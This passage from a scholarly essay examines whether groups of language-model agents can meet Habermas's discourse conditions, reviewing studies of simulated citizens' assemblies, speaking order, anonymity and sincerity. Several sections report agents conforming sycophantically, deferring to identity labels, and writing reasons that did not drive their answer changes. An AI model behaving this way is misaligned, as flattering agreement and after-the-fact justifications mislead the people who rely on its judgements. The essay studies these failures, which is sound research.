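Rountree and Gastil, two scholars of public deliberation, instead had one model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, write every part. They first asked it for ten personas with different positions on a policy question. They then asked whether any critical perspectives or groups were missing, and the model revised the personas. Next, it split them into two groups, received background information, and wrote a scene in which each group discussed the values at stake.

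The user has the model merge the two lists of values and reshuffle the groups. In further scenes, each group proposes ten policy options and then weighs their pros, cons and trade-offs, linking each point to one of the values. Finally, the user instructs the model to rank the options on behalf of each persona, according to that persona's values and perspective.

In the sample discussion of mental health in schools, a parent raises the cost of private therapy, a counsellor says that pupils in crisis wait weeks to see her, and a teacher asks who will have access to the records. A head teacher adds that some pupils have good reason not to want their parents involved. These points are relevant and come from recognizably different positions, and a public official who had overlooked one would benefit from reading the scene.

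Inclusion gets more attention in Rountree and Gastil's simulation than in Plurals, although the model that wrote the cast also judges who is missing from it. The prompts do not mention equal speaking time, sincerity or coercion. A persona can question an assertion only if the model writes the question into the script, so no persona has a guaranteed right to object. Rountree and Gastil described the transcript as artificially tidy and left open whether a model can simulate how people form good judgements. They recommended comparing simulations with human groups, and wanted simulations to complement human deliberation without making the decisions.

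### Two ways to measure a discussion

*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) makes such a comparison, using two kinds of measure from political science. The older kind grades how people talk. For example, the Discourse Quality Index, developed for parliamentary debates, scores contributions on features such as justification, respect and engagement with opposing positions. AQuA automates the scoring with models trained on human coders' judgements.

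A high score on these measures does not mean that the participants learned anything from one another. Bächtiger and Lindell also point out in *“Benchmarking” Deliberative Quality across Sites* that empirical research has not produced threshold values for high and low deliberative quality. Researchers can therefore find that two groups' discussions are equally good by this standard, but it is harder to judge whether either is good enough.

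The Deliberative Reason Index measures whether the members of a group connect reasons to policies in the same way. Before and after a discussion, each participant rates a set of statements about the issue, typically 20 to 40, and ranks a few policies. The index is high when every pair's level of agreement on the statements matches its level of agreement on the policies, so a group can score high without agreeing on a policy.

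For each pair, the researcher calculates two Spearman correlations, which compare the order of two lists. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and −1 means the reverse order. Let *c* be the correlation between the pair's ratings of the statements and *p* the correlation between their policy rankings. The index is then

DRI = 1 − 2 × (the average of |*c* − *p*| over all pairs).

In an example of the calculation, the widow, the nurse and the commuter on the snowy road each rate four statements from 1 (weakest agreement) to 4 (strongest) and rank four policies from 1 (best) to 4 (worst).

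| | Widow | Nurse | Commuter |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Statements (4 = strongest agreement)* | | | |
| The road must be clear by seven | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Nobody should get work they cannot manage | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Every household should do the same share | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| The cost should stay low | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| *Policies (1 = best)* | | | |
| Weekly rota for everyone | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Each contributes what they can | 1 | 3 | 3 |
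| Hire a plough | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Leave it to the town | 3 | 4 | 4 |

With four items and no ties, the correlation is 1 minus a tenth of the sum of the squared differences. The widow's and the nurse's ratings differ by one point on two statements, so the squares add up to 2 and *c* is 0.8. Their policy rankings differ by 2, 2, 1 and 1, so the squares add up to 10 and *p* is 0. They care about nearly the same things, but their policy rankings are uncorrelated, and the gap between the two correlations is 0.8.

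The widow and the commuter have a *c* of −0.8 and a *p* of −0.4, so their gap is 0.4. The nurse and the commuter have a *c* of −0.4 and a *p* of 0.8, so their gap is 1.2. The average gap is 0.8, and the index is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6.

Suppose the widow now explains that she cannot lift a loaded shovel. The nurse has already agreed strongly that nobody should get work they cannot manage, and she realizes that the rota would give the widow such work. Her new ranking puts the plough first, contributions according to ability second, the town third and the rota last. Nobody else changes anything. The three gaps become 0, 0.4 and 0.2, which average 0.2, and the index rises to 0.6. The nurse's ranking now fits her reasons better, although she and the commuter disagree more about policy than before (their *p* has fallen from 0.8 to −0.2).

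Flechtner gives the range of the index as −1 to 1, but the formula allows lower values. For example, if two people rate the statements identically and rank the policies in opposite order, their gap is 2 and the index for the pair is −3.

A more serious limitation is that a group can score 1 without reasoning together. If all three neighbours filled in the same answers, every correlation would be 1 and every gap 0. A designer can also write a prompt that produces a high score. Rountree and Gastil's last prompt requires each persona's ranking to match its values, so a high index for their simulated group might show only that the model followed this instruction.

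The index has a reasonable record with human groups. In *How Deliberation Happens*, Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2024) applied it to 19 deliberative forums and found that it rose in the vast majority of them. The increase depended on the conditions, and group building that activated deliberative norms made the greatest difference. If stating norms has a similar effect on language models, a prompt that spells them out should raise the index more than one that does not.

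### Simulated citizens' assemblies

Flechtner's data come from DelibSim, a simulation environment that *Can LLMs deliberate?* introduced as a benchmark. Five agents discuss a topic for two rounds. The program randomizes the speaking order within each round and passes the full transcript from one speaker to the next. The twelve topics include climate policy, health care, bioethics and urban planning. They come from real citizens' assemblies, whose members had answered the same survey before and after deliberating.

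Flechtner compared three conditions. In the first, the agents answered the survey twice, which shows how much the answers change without discussion. In the second, a basic prompt told them they were in a citizens' assembly on the topic and should deliberate with the others. The third added a list of norms. Eleven model configurations, twelve topics, three conditions and five repetitions gave 1,980 runs, of which 1,320 included a discussion.

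The normative prompt resembles the discourse rules more closely than the Plurals instructions do:

| Condition | In the normative prompt | Enforced by the program |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody with a relevant contribution is excluded | Nothing | Nothing; the group has five agents |
| Equal chance to contribute | Nothing | Random speaking order in two rounds |
| Anyone may question any assertion | Engage with others' arguments | Each speaker receives the transcript |
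| Speakers justify what they assert | Give reasons | Nothing |
| Speakers mean what they say | Be "authentic" | Nothing |
| No coercion | Do not use force in your language | Nothing |
| (U): everyone affected could accept the consequences | Aim at the common good | Nothing |

Some of these translations are loose. Banning forceful language would not stop the recluse, who can hint at his donation courteously, and it would not help a listener who is too deferential to object. Aiming at the common good is a weaker requirement than (U). Most households would be better off under the weekly rota, so an agent could sincerely recommend it for the common good even though the widow could not accept it.

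The word "authentic" is even harder to apply. The agents in the main study had no personas, and no separate lives or interests to express. In most configurations all five also ran on the same model, and five copies of one model will tend to express the same viewpoint.

The prompt also told agents to seek a shared understanding while avoiding premature consensus and the averaging of positions. Plurals' first-generation template, however, tells its agents to reach a consensus, so designers using the same body of theory can give models quite different goals.

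### What the normative prompt changed

| Measure | Human groups | Models, basic prompt | Models, normative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourse quality (AQuA, 0 to 4) | 2.98 | 2.94 for both prompts together | 2.94 for both prompts together |
| Gain in the Deliberative Reason Index | 0.099 | Not reliably above zero | 0.029 |
| Diversity before discussion | 18.8 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Diversity after discussion | 17.6 | 6.9 | 6.8 |

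The simulated discussions scored almost as high on quality as Europolis, a deliberative poll in which people answer a survey before and after discussing the issues. The gap was 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 4, and it narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons (*p* = 0.052). This does not prove that the two are equal, but a gap that small would hardly matter even if it were real. The models' scores varied much less than the human ones, with a standard deviation of about 0.13 against 0.43.

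The gain in the index was about 30% of the human gain. The evidence that the normative prompt caused any gain is mixed. Shuffling the conditions within each topic rarely produced so large a difference (permutation test, *p* = 0.005), which suggests a real effect on these twelve topics. But when Flechtner repeatedly resampled the topics to see how much the result depended on the choice of topics, the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.004 to 0.076. It includes zero, so a different set of topics might have shown no improvement.

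The human figure is uncertain too. Its interval, from 0.026 to 0.196, overlaps the one for the models, so "about 30%" is a rough estimate. The comparison is also between two short rounds of text and human assemblies, which commonly last for days and include expert briefings.

Flechtner reports that the models did better on concrete local questions than on ethically contested ones. The largest gain, about 0.24, was on a dispute over a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, while the effect was negative for Swiss health care reform and for a policy on begging in Uppsala, Sweden. No effect on an individual topic remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The division between concrete and contested questions is also doubtful, because some of the Fremantle participants regarded the bridge as irreplaceable heritage and thought that replacing it would diminish the town. In Habermas's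 terms that is an ethical question about who the residents are, even though it concerns a particular bridge.

The clearest result is that the model groups began with less diverse views than the human groups. Flechtner measured diversity as the average distance between participants' survey answers, and the model groups began at about a third of the human level. Groups that mixed models from different companies began with an average distance of about 9.5, still only half the human level. The agents acknowledged one another and elaborated on shared positions, but they rarely defended incompatible ones.

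Human groups moved closer together during deliberation, but the model groups moved slightly apart. Flechtner calls this a reversal of the human pattern, which seems too strong for an increase of 0.26 to 0.37. Agents that start with nearly the same answers have little room to converge, and almost any change will separate them.

The low starting diversity also affects how to interpret the index. If agents begin with similar views, the index may improve because they have refined a shared outlook, without any of them having to accommodate a different one. Flechtner therefore treats discourse quality, the index and diversity as three necessary conditions for showing that a system can deliberate. Meeting all three would still not prove that it can.

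Flechtner also cites a test in which Kreia Umbelino and Veri compared 54 individual models with 526 people who had taken part in deliberations. Human answers scored 0.34 on average and model answers 0.18. However, humans consistently outperformed only 23 of the models, and the other 31 did about as well as humans across the cases. The models had not taken part in a discussion or read one, so little can be concluded from the result about what a discussion could add.

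The systems in the main study, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, date from late 2025, and their developers have since released several newer generations. Flechtner used them with no added training for deliberation, so the findings apply to ordinary models given these prompts. A model trained to reason across different perspectives could behave differently.

### Giving the agents different views

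An obvious remedy for five similar agents is to give them different personas. Flechtner tried this in a pilot with three topics, two models and 60 discussions. Flechtner based the personas on the real assembly members, grouping them into five clusters per topic by how they had rated the statements. A language model then turned each cluster's most distinctive ratings into a short description of a viewpoint, without age, occupation or any other personal attribute.

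Using only the description and the full list of statements, a second model had to identify at least three of the five statements that defined the cluster, and whether the cluster agreed or disagreed with them. If it failed, the first model rewrote the description. An acceptable persona took about six attempts on average. Each discussion had one agent from every cluster.

This raised the starting diversity from about 7.5 to 27.7, well above the human level of 18.8. Part of the excess probably comes from the method, because the descriptions emphasize the views on which a cluster differs most from the average, and some clusters were tiny. In the discussion of Australian energy policy, one agent represented a single person and another represented fourteen, but both had an equal voice. That may suit a principle under which every affected position counts, but it does not reproduce the spread of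 opinion among the participants.

The index fell by 0.058, a change that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.456). The agents came to agree somewhat more about the statements, but their agreement on policies did not change. In human assemblies on the same topics, both kinds of agreement rose, and agreement on policies rose more. Flechtner infers that the models tend to adjust their reasons to fit their preferences, while people do the opposite.

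The data do not establish that inference, since greater agreement on reasons with no change on policies does not show that the policies were driving the reasons. A simpler explanation is that the prompt told each agent to adopt its viewpoint *consistently* in both the discussion and the survey. An agent that followed this instruction could not be persuaded, even though the normative prompt asked it to consider other perspectives and work towards a shared understanding.

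Without the first instruction, the personas may drift back to the model's usual opinions, and without the second there is no discourse. But Habermas's speakers hold a position only as long as they find the reasons for it convincing. A fairer pilot would give the agents starting positions and explicit permission to change them for good reasons.

### Do the agents respond to one another?

Flechtner's survey could show that an agent's answers had changed, but not whether another agent's argument had changed them. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tested this directly on six models, most of them newer than Flechtner's, including GPT-6-sol. They varied whether the agents could see one another, but did not vary the wording of the norms or repeat Flechtner's measurements.

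Jang and colleagues placed six agents with Korean personas in each group, usually three on each side of a policy question, and had them speak once in each of three rounds. Each agent stated its position privately before the discussion and after every round. In a control condition, which they call a sealed monologue, the same agents wrote three contributions but saw only their own.

In the discussions, between 35% and 50% of the agents changed sides, and their replies referred to one another more often as the rounds went on. But in five of the six models, the sealed monologues led to nearly the same final split of opinion, so much of the movement did not require anyone else's arguments. Asking the agents again without letting them write anything changed 16% of answers and left the groups close to an even split, so writing at length seems to have moved them further than repetition did.

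The other agents did shift the result by about a third of an agent per group beyond the random variation between runs. Most of this shift was on whether environmental policy should rely on penalties or voluntary effort, the one question on which the personas had initially been divided. This fits Flechtner's concern about diversity, since agents can learn more from each other when they disagree.

Jang and colleagues also had two judge models score the transcripts on parts of the Discourse Quality Index. The sealed monologues scored at least as high as the discussions on justification, respect and orientation to the common good. Plurals' instructions and Flechtner's normative prompt require these same qualities. An agent can display all of them without encountering another participant, so they are poor evidence that a discourse has taken place. Groups in which nobody changed sides also scored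 at least as well as the other groups on every measure except orientation to the common good.

Flechtner's gains were small, but the normative prompt might have had a larger effect with a different survey format. In the second survey, the prompt listed all of the agent's earlier ratings and rankings before asking it to update them, which may have made the agent less likely to change its answers. Jang and colleagues found that, in every model, an agent changed sides far less often when a single line restated its starting position. Running Flechtner's second survey with and without the earlier answers would test whether the reminder limited the gains.

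Opinions were still too uniform with the newer models. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-6-sol 640 detailed personas and asked them questions from Korean national surveys. Two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region gave the same pair of answers in almost half of all cases, whereas two real respondents did so in 4% to 8%. Personas with a full life story matched the survey results no better than a bare list of demographic attributes.

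To compare the simulation with actual deliberation, the researchers used a 2017 poll on whether South Korea should finish building two nuclear reactors. They built 498 agents from the records of real respondents, matching the panel's initial opinions, sex and age. Among panel members who chose a side, support for finishing the reactors was 57% at first, 59.3% after they had studied the issue and 59.2% after three days of discussion. Initial support among the models' agents ranged from 29% to 89%, and all six models ended with a majority for stopping construction. The simulation lacked the real session's experts and moderators, but the models' levels of support already differed from the panel's before any discussion began.

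Jang and colleagues then gave each agent an argument against its current position and changed only the argument's source label. In all six models, fewer agents switched sides when the label named another participant than when there was no label. When the argument was labeled as coming from the agent's own previous turn, 81% to 93% switched. The wording was identical each time, so the quality of the argument cannot explain the difference.

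## Can a protocol secure equal voice and freedom from coercion?

A designer can simply remove the source labels that swayed Jang and colleagues' agents, because the program controls what each agent sees. It also controls who speaks, when, and for how long. This makes an equal chance to contribute and freedom from coercion look like the easiest discourse conditions to enforce. Designers have at least six devices for the purpose:

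| Device | Discourse rule it serves | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Equal number of turns | Equal chance to contribute | Whether a contribution has any influence |
| Equal length | Equal chance to contribute | A new objection may need more words than a familiar claim |
| Random speaking order | Equal chance to contribute | Somebody still speaks first in each discussion |
| Simultaneous answers | No coercion | Pressure from the second round on |
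| Hidden identities | No coercion | Pressure from a majority; relevant facts about the speaker |
| Right to object | Anyone may question any assertion | Whether a speaker uses it, and whether anyone must reply |

Differences in how much agents write may do less harm than expected. In *When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026), prompting some agents to be extraverted generally made their justifications longer but did not reliably give them more influence over the group's answer.

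Hiding identities has a much clearer effect. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) ran groups of five copies of a model and showed each agent its own last answer and that of one other agent. When the two answers differed, the researchers measured how often the agent adopted the other's answer and how often it repeated its own. Copies of one model are equally reliable on average, so these rates should be nearly equal if agents judge only the content. For Qwen-32B on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, the rate of adopting the other's answer was higher by 0.608, where 1 would mean that agents always adopted it. Removing the labels that showed who had written each answer reduced the difference to 0.024.

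The direction of this bias varies. Jang and colleagues' agents favoured text labelled as their own, whereas most of Choi and colleagues' agents favoured the other agent's.

Hiding identities also has drawbacks. An agent that cannot tell which answer is its own cannot take on the duty to justify what it has asserted. Among people, anonymity can also hide a reason, since "I can't lift a loaded shovel" counts for more when the neighbours know that the widow wrote it. Anonymity may not improve the group's answers much either. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026), three copies of GPT-5.5 decided whether given evidence supported a claim, and anonymity changed their accuracy by at most one or two percentage points.

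### Assigning blame on Reddit

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, compared how models judge moral dilemmas when they answer simultaneously and when they answer in turn. They started with more than 3,000 posts from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, and chose the 1,000 on which commenters disagreed most. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash then debated these posts in pairs. Each model had to blame the poster, the other party, both or neither, or ask for more information, and explain its verdict in at most two paragraphs. A debate ended when the models agreed or after four rounds.

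Under the simultaneous protocol, each model in a pair gave its first verdict before seeing the other's. These verdicts matched on between half and two thirds of the dilemmas. GPT-4.1 rarely changed its verdict afterward. Against Claude, it did so in 3.1% of dilemmas, while Claude changed in 28.2%. Against Gemini, it changed in 0.6% (six of 1,000 dilemmas), while Gemini changed in 41.2%. Claude and Gemini changed about equally often against each other (34.1% and 33.3%). Depending on the pair, 9% to 17% of debates ended without agreement.

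GPT-4.1 was also the most lenient judge. In the first round it sided with the poster in 79% to 85% of cases, compared with 51% to 56% for the other two models. The final verdicts in its debates largely followed GPT-4.1's pattern. Both speakers had the same number of turns and the same length limit, but the one that kept its position had far more influence.

The sequential protocol reversed this. When Claude spoke first and GPT-4.1 second, nearly 90% of debates ended in the first round, because GPT-4.1 agreed with the verdict it had just read. When GPT-4.1 spoke first, only about 40% did. The two models had agreed in the first round on 66% of dilemmas when neither could see the other's answer, so GPT-4.1 seems to have been swayed by Claude's verdict, while Claude may even have become less likely to agree after reading GPT-4.1's.

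To separate stubbornness from conformity, Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model that gives each possible verdict *v* a score:

score(*v*) = *m* + *d* + *α* (if *v* was the speaker's own last verdict) + *β* × (votes for *v* in earlier rounds) + *γ* × (votes for *v* already cast in this round)

Here *m* is the speaker's general leaning towards *v*, and *d* is how strongly the particular dilemma favours *v*. The higher the score, the more likely the speaker is to choose *v*. The table shows the factor by which each influence multiplied the odds of choosing a verdict, so 1 means no effect.

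| Influence | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own last verdict (*α*) | 8.31 | 4.39 | 2.76 |
| Each vote in earlier rounds (*β*) | 1.30 | 1.47 | 0.99 |
| Each vote already cast in this round (*γ*) | 9.20 | 1.03 | 5.21 |

GPT-4.1 changed its position the least of any model when all the models answered simultaneously, but it conformed the most to the previous speaker when they took turns. A designer who had tested it only with simultaneous answers would have expected it to keep its position in any discussion.

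When all three models debated in sequence, they agreed on nearly every dilemma, and the speaking order affected the verdict. The group sided with the poster in over 70% of cases when GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude last, but this tendency disappeared when Claude spoke second. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each experiment only once, and newer models have replaced all three. These effects may well differ in size today, so designers would have to measure them again for each model.

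The prompts for both protocols included the same rule against adopting an incorrect verdict merely for the sake of consensus. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen deleted the part of the prompt that contained this rule, the models changed their verdicts in simultaneous debates as often as before. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) similarly reports that, on questions with known answers, a prompt that rewarded correctness over agreement did not reduce the number of agents switching from a right answer to a wrong one.

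A prompt in favour of consensus had more effect. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen gave agreement the same importance as correctness, all three models changed their verdicts more often. Their figures for consensus are mixed, though they write that it did not become more common. The share of debates without agreement fell from 17.4% to 7.3% for GPT-4.1 and Gemini and from 9.4% to 6.2% for GPT-4.1 and Claude, but rose slightly, from 11.5% to 12.9%, for Claude and Gemini.

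### The advantage of speaking first

Agreement is harder to evaluate on moral dilemmas than on questions with an answer key. Xu and colleagues used questions with known answers from science, mathematics and general reasoning tests. They grouped two copies of a weaker model with one stronger model, had the three speak in turn for four rounds, and took a majority vote. They repeated this with ten combinations of models.

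When the two sides started with different answers and the group adopted one of them, it chose the stronger model's answer 79.8% of the time if that model spoke first and 58.8% of the time if it spoke last. The group's accuracy fell from 68.8% to 66.4%. Every agent had four turns in both versions, so equal turns did not give the stronger model an equal chance to convince the others.

Ji ran every discussion in all six speaking orders. The best and worst orders differed in accuracy by 1.6 to 8 percentage points, depending on the test. A sceptic speaking first tended to make the group reject claims, and an advocate speaking first tended to make it accept them. Randomizing the order would spread the advantage of speaking first fairly over many discussions, but each single result would still depend on the order drawn. Running the same discussion in several orders is more informative, because the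 designer can see which results stay the same when the order changes.

Simultaneous answers protect agents from one another's influence only in the first round. After that, agents read one another's answers and can agree too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. According to *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025), sycophancy leads debates to early consensus and makes them less accurate than a single agent.

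Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, looked for the moment an agent gives in. They used groups of three copies of a small model and, as a control, had the same agents reconsider their answers for the same number of rounds without seeing each other. They interrupted agents that were about to change their answer and made them answer before writing any reasoning. In the debates, 49% to 65% of these agents already gave the new answer, depending on the model, compared with 13% to 35% in the control. The reasons the agents went on to write were therefore often not what had changed their answer.

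This alone does not show that they gave in to pressure, because an agent could find an argument convincing as soon as it reads it. Batra and colleagues also found that other agents' reasoning influenced an agent more than their answers alone did. Still, the result makes a transcript full of reasons weak evidence that an agent weighed them before it agreed.

### Equal turns for copies of one model

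Equal turns are meant to keep one participant's judgement from crowding out another's. If all the speakers are copies of one model, it isn't obvious that there is more than one judgement to protect. Batra and colleagues measured this by asking how many independent voters a group is worth. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the general formula: if *n* voters tend to make the same mistakes, with a correlation of *ρ* between them, they are worth

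*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent voters. Three voters who are always right or wrong together have a correlation of 1 and are worth one voter. With a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten.

On questions where the three copies had initially disagreed, they were together worth only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for copies that reconsidered alone. After three rounds, debate also produced 3 to 7 percentage points more unanimous wrong answers. Three speakers who agree after debate can therefore represent far fewer than three independent opinions, even if the program divided the speaking time fairly.

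Personas can make copies of a model start from different positions, but they do not ensure that those positions last. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) had 25 agents with personas, all running on one small model, discuss abortion, climate policy, immigration or a country's political direction for ten rounds. Twelve agents started on each side and one in the middle. In a control, the same agents wrote just as often but read only their own earlier texts.

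The solo agents lost 44% of the variance in their positions on average, nearly all of it by the second round. Groups in which everyone read everyone lost 86%. Across all the networks Fadel and colleagues tried, groups ended with less varied positions than the solo agents in 98 of 108 runs. In 53 runs, every agent that still took a side ended on the same one. On average, solo agents became more moderate, while agents in groups became more extreme rather than meeting in the middle.

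Habermas would welcome convergence produced by good reasons, and the experiment cannot rule that out, but its results varied between runs. Fadel and colleagues ran each combination of model, topic and network three times, with new random starting arrangements. Only 8 of the 36 combinations produced the same kind of final state, such as full consensus or a surviving minority, in all three runs. If arguments had decided the discussions, the starting arrangements should have mattered less.

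Equality between positions still matters among copies, and giving every agent the same number of turns does not provide it. Batra and colleagues looked at groups that started with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous, and found that 73% to 83% of them had adopted the initial majority's answer. This suggests that an organizer who gives one position two of the three seats has largely decided the result.

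Habermas saw a similar problem in Immanuel Kant's moral theory. Kant assumed that a person judging alone could project himself into everybody else's situation. Habermas objected that such a judge overlooks the traditions through which people interpret themselves and the world. A model that speaks in turn as the widow, the nurse and the recluse is close to Kant's solitary judge, even if it gives each role the same number of lines, because the people themselves are still absent.

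### Who could suffer the coercion?

*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) traces conformity between agents largely to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards the answers people prefer and, on this account, discourages dissent. The organizer's prompt also influences the agents, sometimes before the discussion begins. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen had Gemini judge the Reddit dilemmas alone, it sided with the poster in about 27% of cases. With the debate prompt, it did so in about 51%, before it had read any other agent's answer.

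One objection to calling such influences internal coercion is that coercion needs a victim. The tenant who always defers to the recluse has interests and a judgement of her own, and her deference keeps her from acting on them. A language model had no earlier convictions for training to suppress, because training produced both its tendency to hold a position and its tendency to give way. It also has nothing to lose by disagreeing. On this view, a model that agrees too easily is a faulty instrument, and calling this coercion obscures the fault.

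People also owe their dispositions to an upbringing they did not choose, and others can still coerce them, so the origin of a model's dispositions does not show that it cannot be coerced. The stronger part of the objection is that a model has no interests that coercion could harm, but this would fail if models turned out to have interests.

Others can be harmed even if the model can't. Suppose an agent speaking for the tenant drops her objection because the model tends to agree. If the town relies on the result, she bears the consequences. On this second view, the ban on coercion protects the people whom the agents represent.

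This view better explains why the condition matters, but it gives the designer a difficult task. If the tenant defers in real life, a persona built faithfully from her past statements will defer too. The discourse rules require what she would say if she felt free to contradict the recluse, which her past statements do not contain. The designer would have to guess, or ask her when she can speak freely. The view also offers little guidance on agents without personas, which represent nobody in particular.

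Habermas wanted participants to say yes or no only because of the better reasons. A designer can test this without finding a victim of coercion, by holding the arguments constant, varying something that is not a reason, and seeing whether the answers change. Batra and colleagues did this with an agent's previous answer and the answer of another agent that disagreed. They swapped the labels showing who had written each answer and left the wording unchanged. In all three models, the agent moved towards whichever text carried its own label. The effect was about forty times as large as that of moving the text to another place in the prompt.

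Changing the speaking order is a less clean test because it also changes the arguments that later speakers write. Neither this test nor changing the labels would detect a tendency that affects every version of the discussion in the same way, such as the recluse's polite tone always influencing a model more than the tenant's anger.

### Estlund's case against mirroring the ideal

The American philosopher David Estlund argued that when a designer cannot remove a distortion, it can be a mistake to keep all the other conditions as strictly as possible. In *Democracy and the Real Speech Situation*, Estlund (2006) considered what he called the mirroring doctrine, the demand that real political discussions resemble the ideal one as closely as they can.

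Estlund accepted that an ideal discussion tends to produce good decisions, because unequal power does not skew the result and the stronger reasons can prevail. But in real politics somebody usually uses power. He then drew on the problem of the second best, an idea from economics. When one of several desirable conditions fails, departing from the others too may bring a better outcome than meeting them.

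Suppose the recluse has already hinted to the mayor about his donation. The other residents hold an orderly meeting, with three minutes for each household, and send the mayor their reasons. Keeping to the rules does not reduce the recluse's advantage. If the residents picketed the town hall, they would move even further from the ideal discussion, but the mayor's decision might come closer to what that discussion would have produced.

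Estlund called this countervailing power. It does not restore the ideal. If two people hold guns to each other's heads, the second gun limits what the first can achieve, but their discussion is still not free. He allowed such measures only on behalf of views that power had denied a proper hearing, and only in proportion to the distortion. The ideal remains useful for detecting that distortion. He also thought Habermas was closer to this position than many readers assume, because Habermas wanted an unruly public sphere outside the formal institutions.

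### Giving some voices more weight

Xu and colleagues tried something comparable in their simulated groups. They found that the stronger model lost influence when it spoke last, so they prompted it to be less agreeable. The group then adopted its answer in 68.4% of disagreements, up from 58.8%, and accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points. When they also made the weaker models more agreeable, the stronger model's influence rose further, to 71.4%, but accuracy fell from 68.1% to 67.2%. The weaker models had evidently contributed something useful. Estlund's demand for proportion should prevent this kind of overcorrection.

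Fadel and colleagues gave extra weight to positions that were about to disappear. Their program removed names, merged nearly identical arguments, told the agents that the number of arguments is not a reason, and showed a side's earlier texts again when it was about to disappear. An agent could change its position only if it moved in the same direction whichever side's arguments it read first. These measures preserved some minorities, and the number of runs in which all agents that took a side chose the same one fell from 53 to 5. But in 91 of 108 runs the variance still fell by at least half, on average about one round later than without the measures.

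Such measures require somebody to decide which voice is at a disadvantage. Xu and colleagues had an answer key and knew which model was more reliable. The snow rota has no answer key, and an organizer who sympathizes with the widow could call her position disadvantaged whenever she fails to win. Estlund would look for power in the process and leave the conclusion open. A designer could do this by adjusting the weights until reversing the speaking order no longer changes the result, which requires no opinion about what the result should be. That method works for order effects, but it doesn't show how much weight to give a view that the model's training disfavours.

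Another reply is that equality has value apart from its results. The residents may think that each household is owed an equal say, even if an unequal one would produce a better rota. This is persuasive when the agents represent real households, because the others could fairly ask why one of them counts for more. Estlund permits extra weight only as a remedy, so his argument does not support the general freedom to weight voices that led Plurals to drop equality. He also concedes that countervailing power can escalate a conflict, and compares the risk to that of civil disobedience, which people have to judge case by case.

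Estlund made an exception for courts and legislatures, where he thought strict rules should apply. These bodies have clear boundaries, few members, whose conduct is easy to watch, and only a small place in public life. People who object to the proceedings can also use rougher methods elsewhere. For example, opponents of farm subsidies who may not play recordings of ringing cash registers and mooing cattle in the chamber can still play them in the street.

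A simulated discourse resembles a legislature in most of these respects, and a program can enforce its rules more strictly than any chairman. However, the agents cannot take their objections outside the simulation and protest there. An objection that the protocol or the model suppresses can return only if the organizer notices the omission or the people affected can inspect the result and protest. If neither is possible, Estlund's reasons for strict rules in a legislature do not apply to the simulation.

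## Can a simulated speaker be sincere?

A program can give every persona the same number of turns, but it cannot make a participant mean what it says. Even among people, argument cannot settle sincerity as it can truth and rightness. A neighbour who wants everyone out shovelling snow before seven can give the school bus as her reason whether she means it or is using it as a pretext. Habermas held that speakers vindicate a claim to sincerity by acting consistently with it, so her neighbours will learn more about her motive by seeing whether she still wants them out that early in the school holidays, when no bus runs. Monti (2026) uses Habermas's point against chatbots in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*.

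A designer who wants a simulated speaker to be sincere needs some actions to compare with what it says. Plurals avoided this problem by dropping sincerity from its ideals. Flechtner's normative prompt told the agents to be "authentic", but the program did not check whether they were.

### A message type that required belief

Software engineers had already written a sincerity condition in the 1990s. They wanted programs from different companies to exchange messages, for instance to trade on their owners' behalf, and a program needs to know what it may conclude from a message it receives. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an association of companies and universities registered in Geneva, issued a specification for such a language in 1997. In the version that FIPA (2002) adopted as a standard, agent *i* may inform agent *j* of a proposition φ only if

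*B*ᵢφ ∧ ¬*B*ᵢ(*Bif*ⱼφ ∨ *Uif*ⱼφ)

Here *B*ᵢφ means that the sender believes φ. *Bif*ⱼφ means that the receiver believes φ or its opposite, and *Uif*ⱼφ means that the receiver leans one way without being certain. So the sender must believe what it asserts, and must not believe that the receiver already has a view on φ. The sender wants the receiver to believe φ too, written *B*ⱼφ, but the receiver may distrust the sender and not accept φ.

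The first half of the condition is Habermas's sincerity rule written as a formula, but the whole condition is stricter than a discussion needs. An agent that closes a negotiation by repeating the agreed price violates the second half, because it knows that the other side knows the price. A sender has to use a separate message type, *disconfirm*, to contradict a receiver who holds the opposite view. The first half also prevents a devil's advocate from informing anyone of a claim she argues for but does not believe.

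In a footnote to the definition of *confirm*, a related message type, FIPA (2000) acknowledged that an agent might have reasons to be insincere, such as protecting confidential information, but put such cases outside the scope of the specification. This was a large exclusion for a language meant for trade, since an agent bargaining for a buyer has reason to hide the highest price the buyer would pay.

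### Beliefs that nobody can inspect

Michael Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, asked how anyone could tell whether a program obeyed the sincerity condition. He treated the condition as an ordinary software specification. Verifying it means showing that whenever the program sends *inform* φ, it believes φ. Nobody could carry out this proof, because nobody knew how to attribute beliefs of FIPA's kind to a program.

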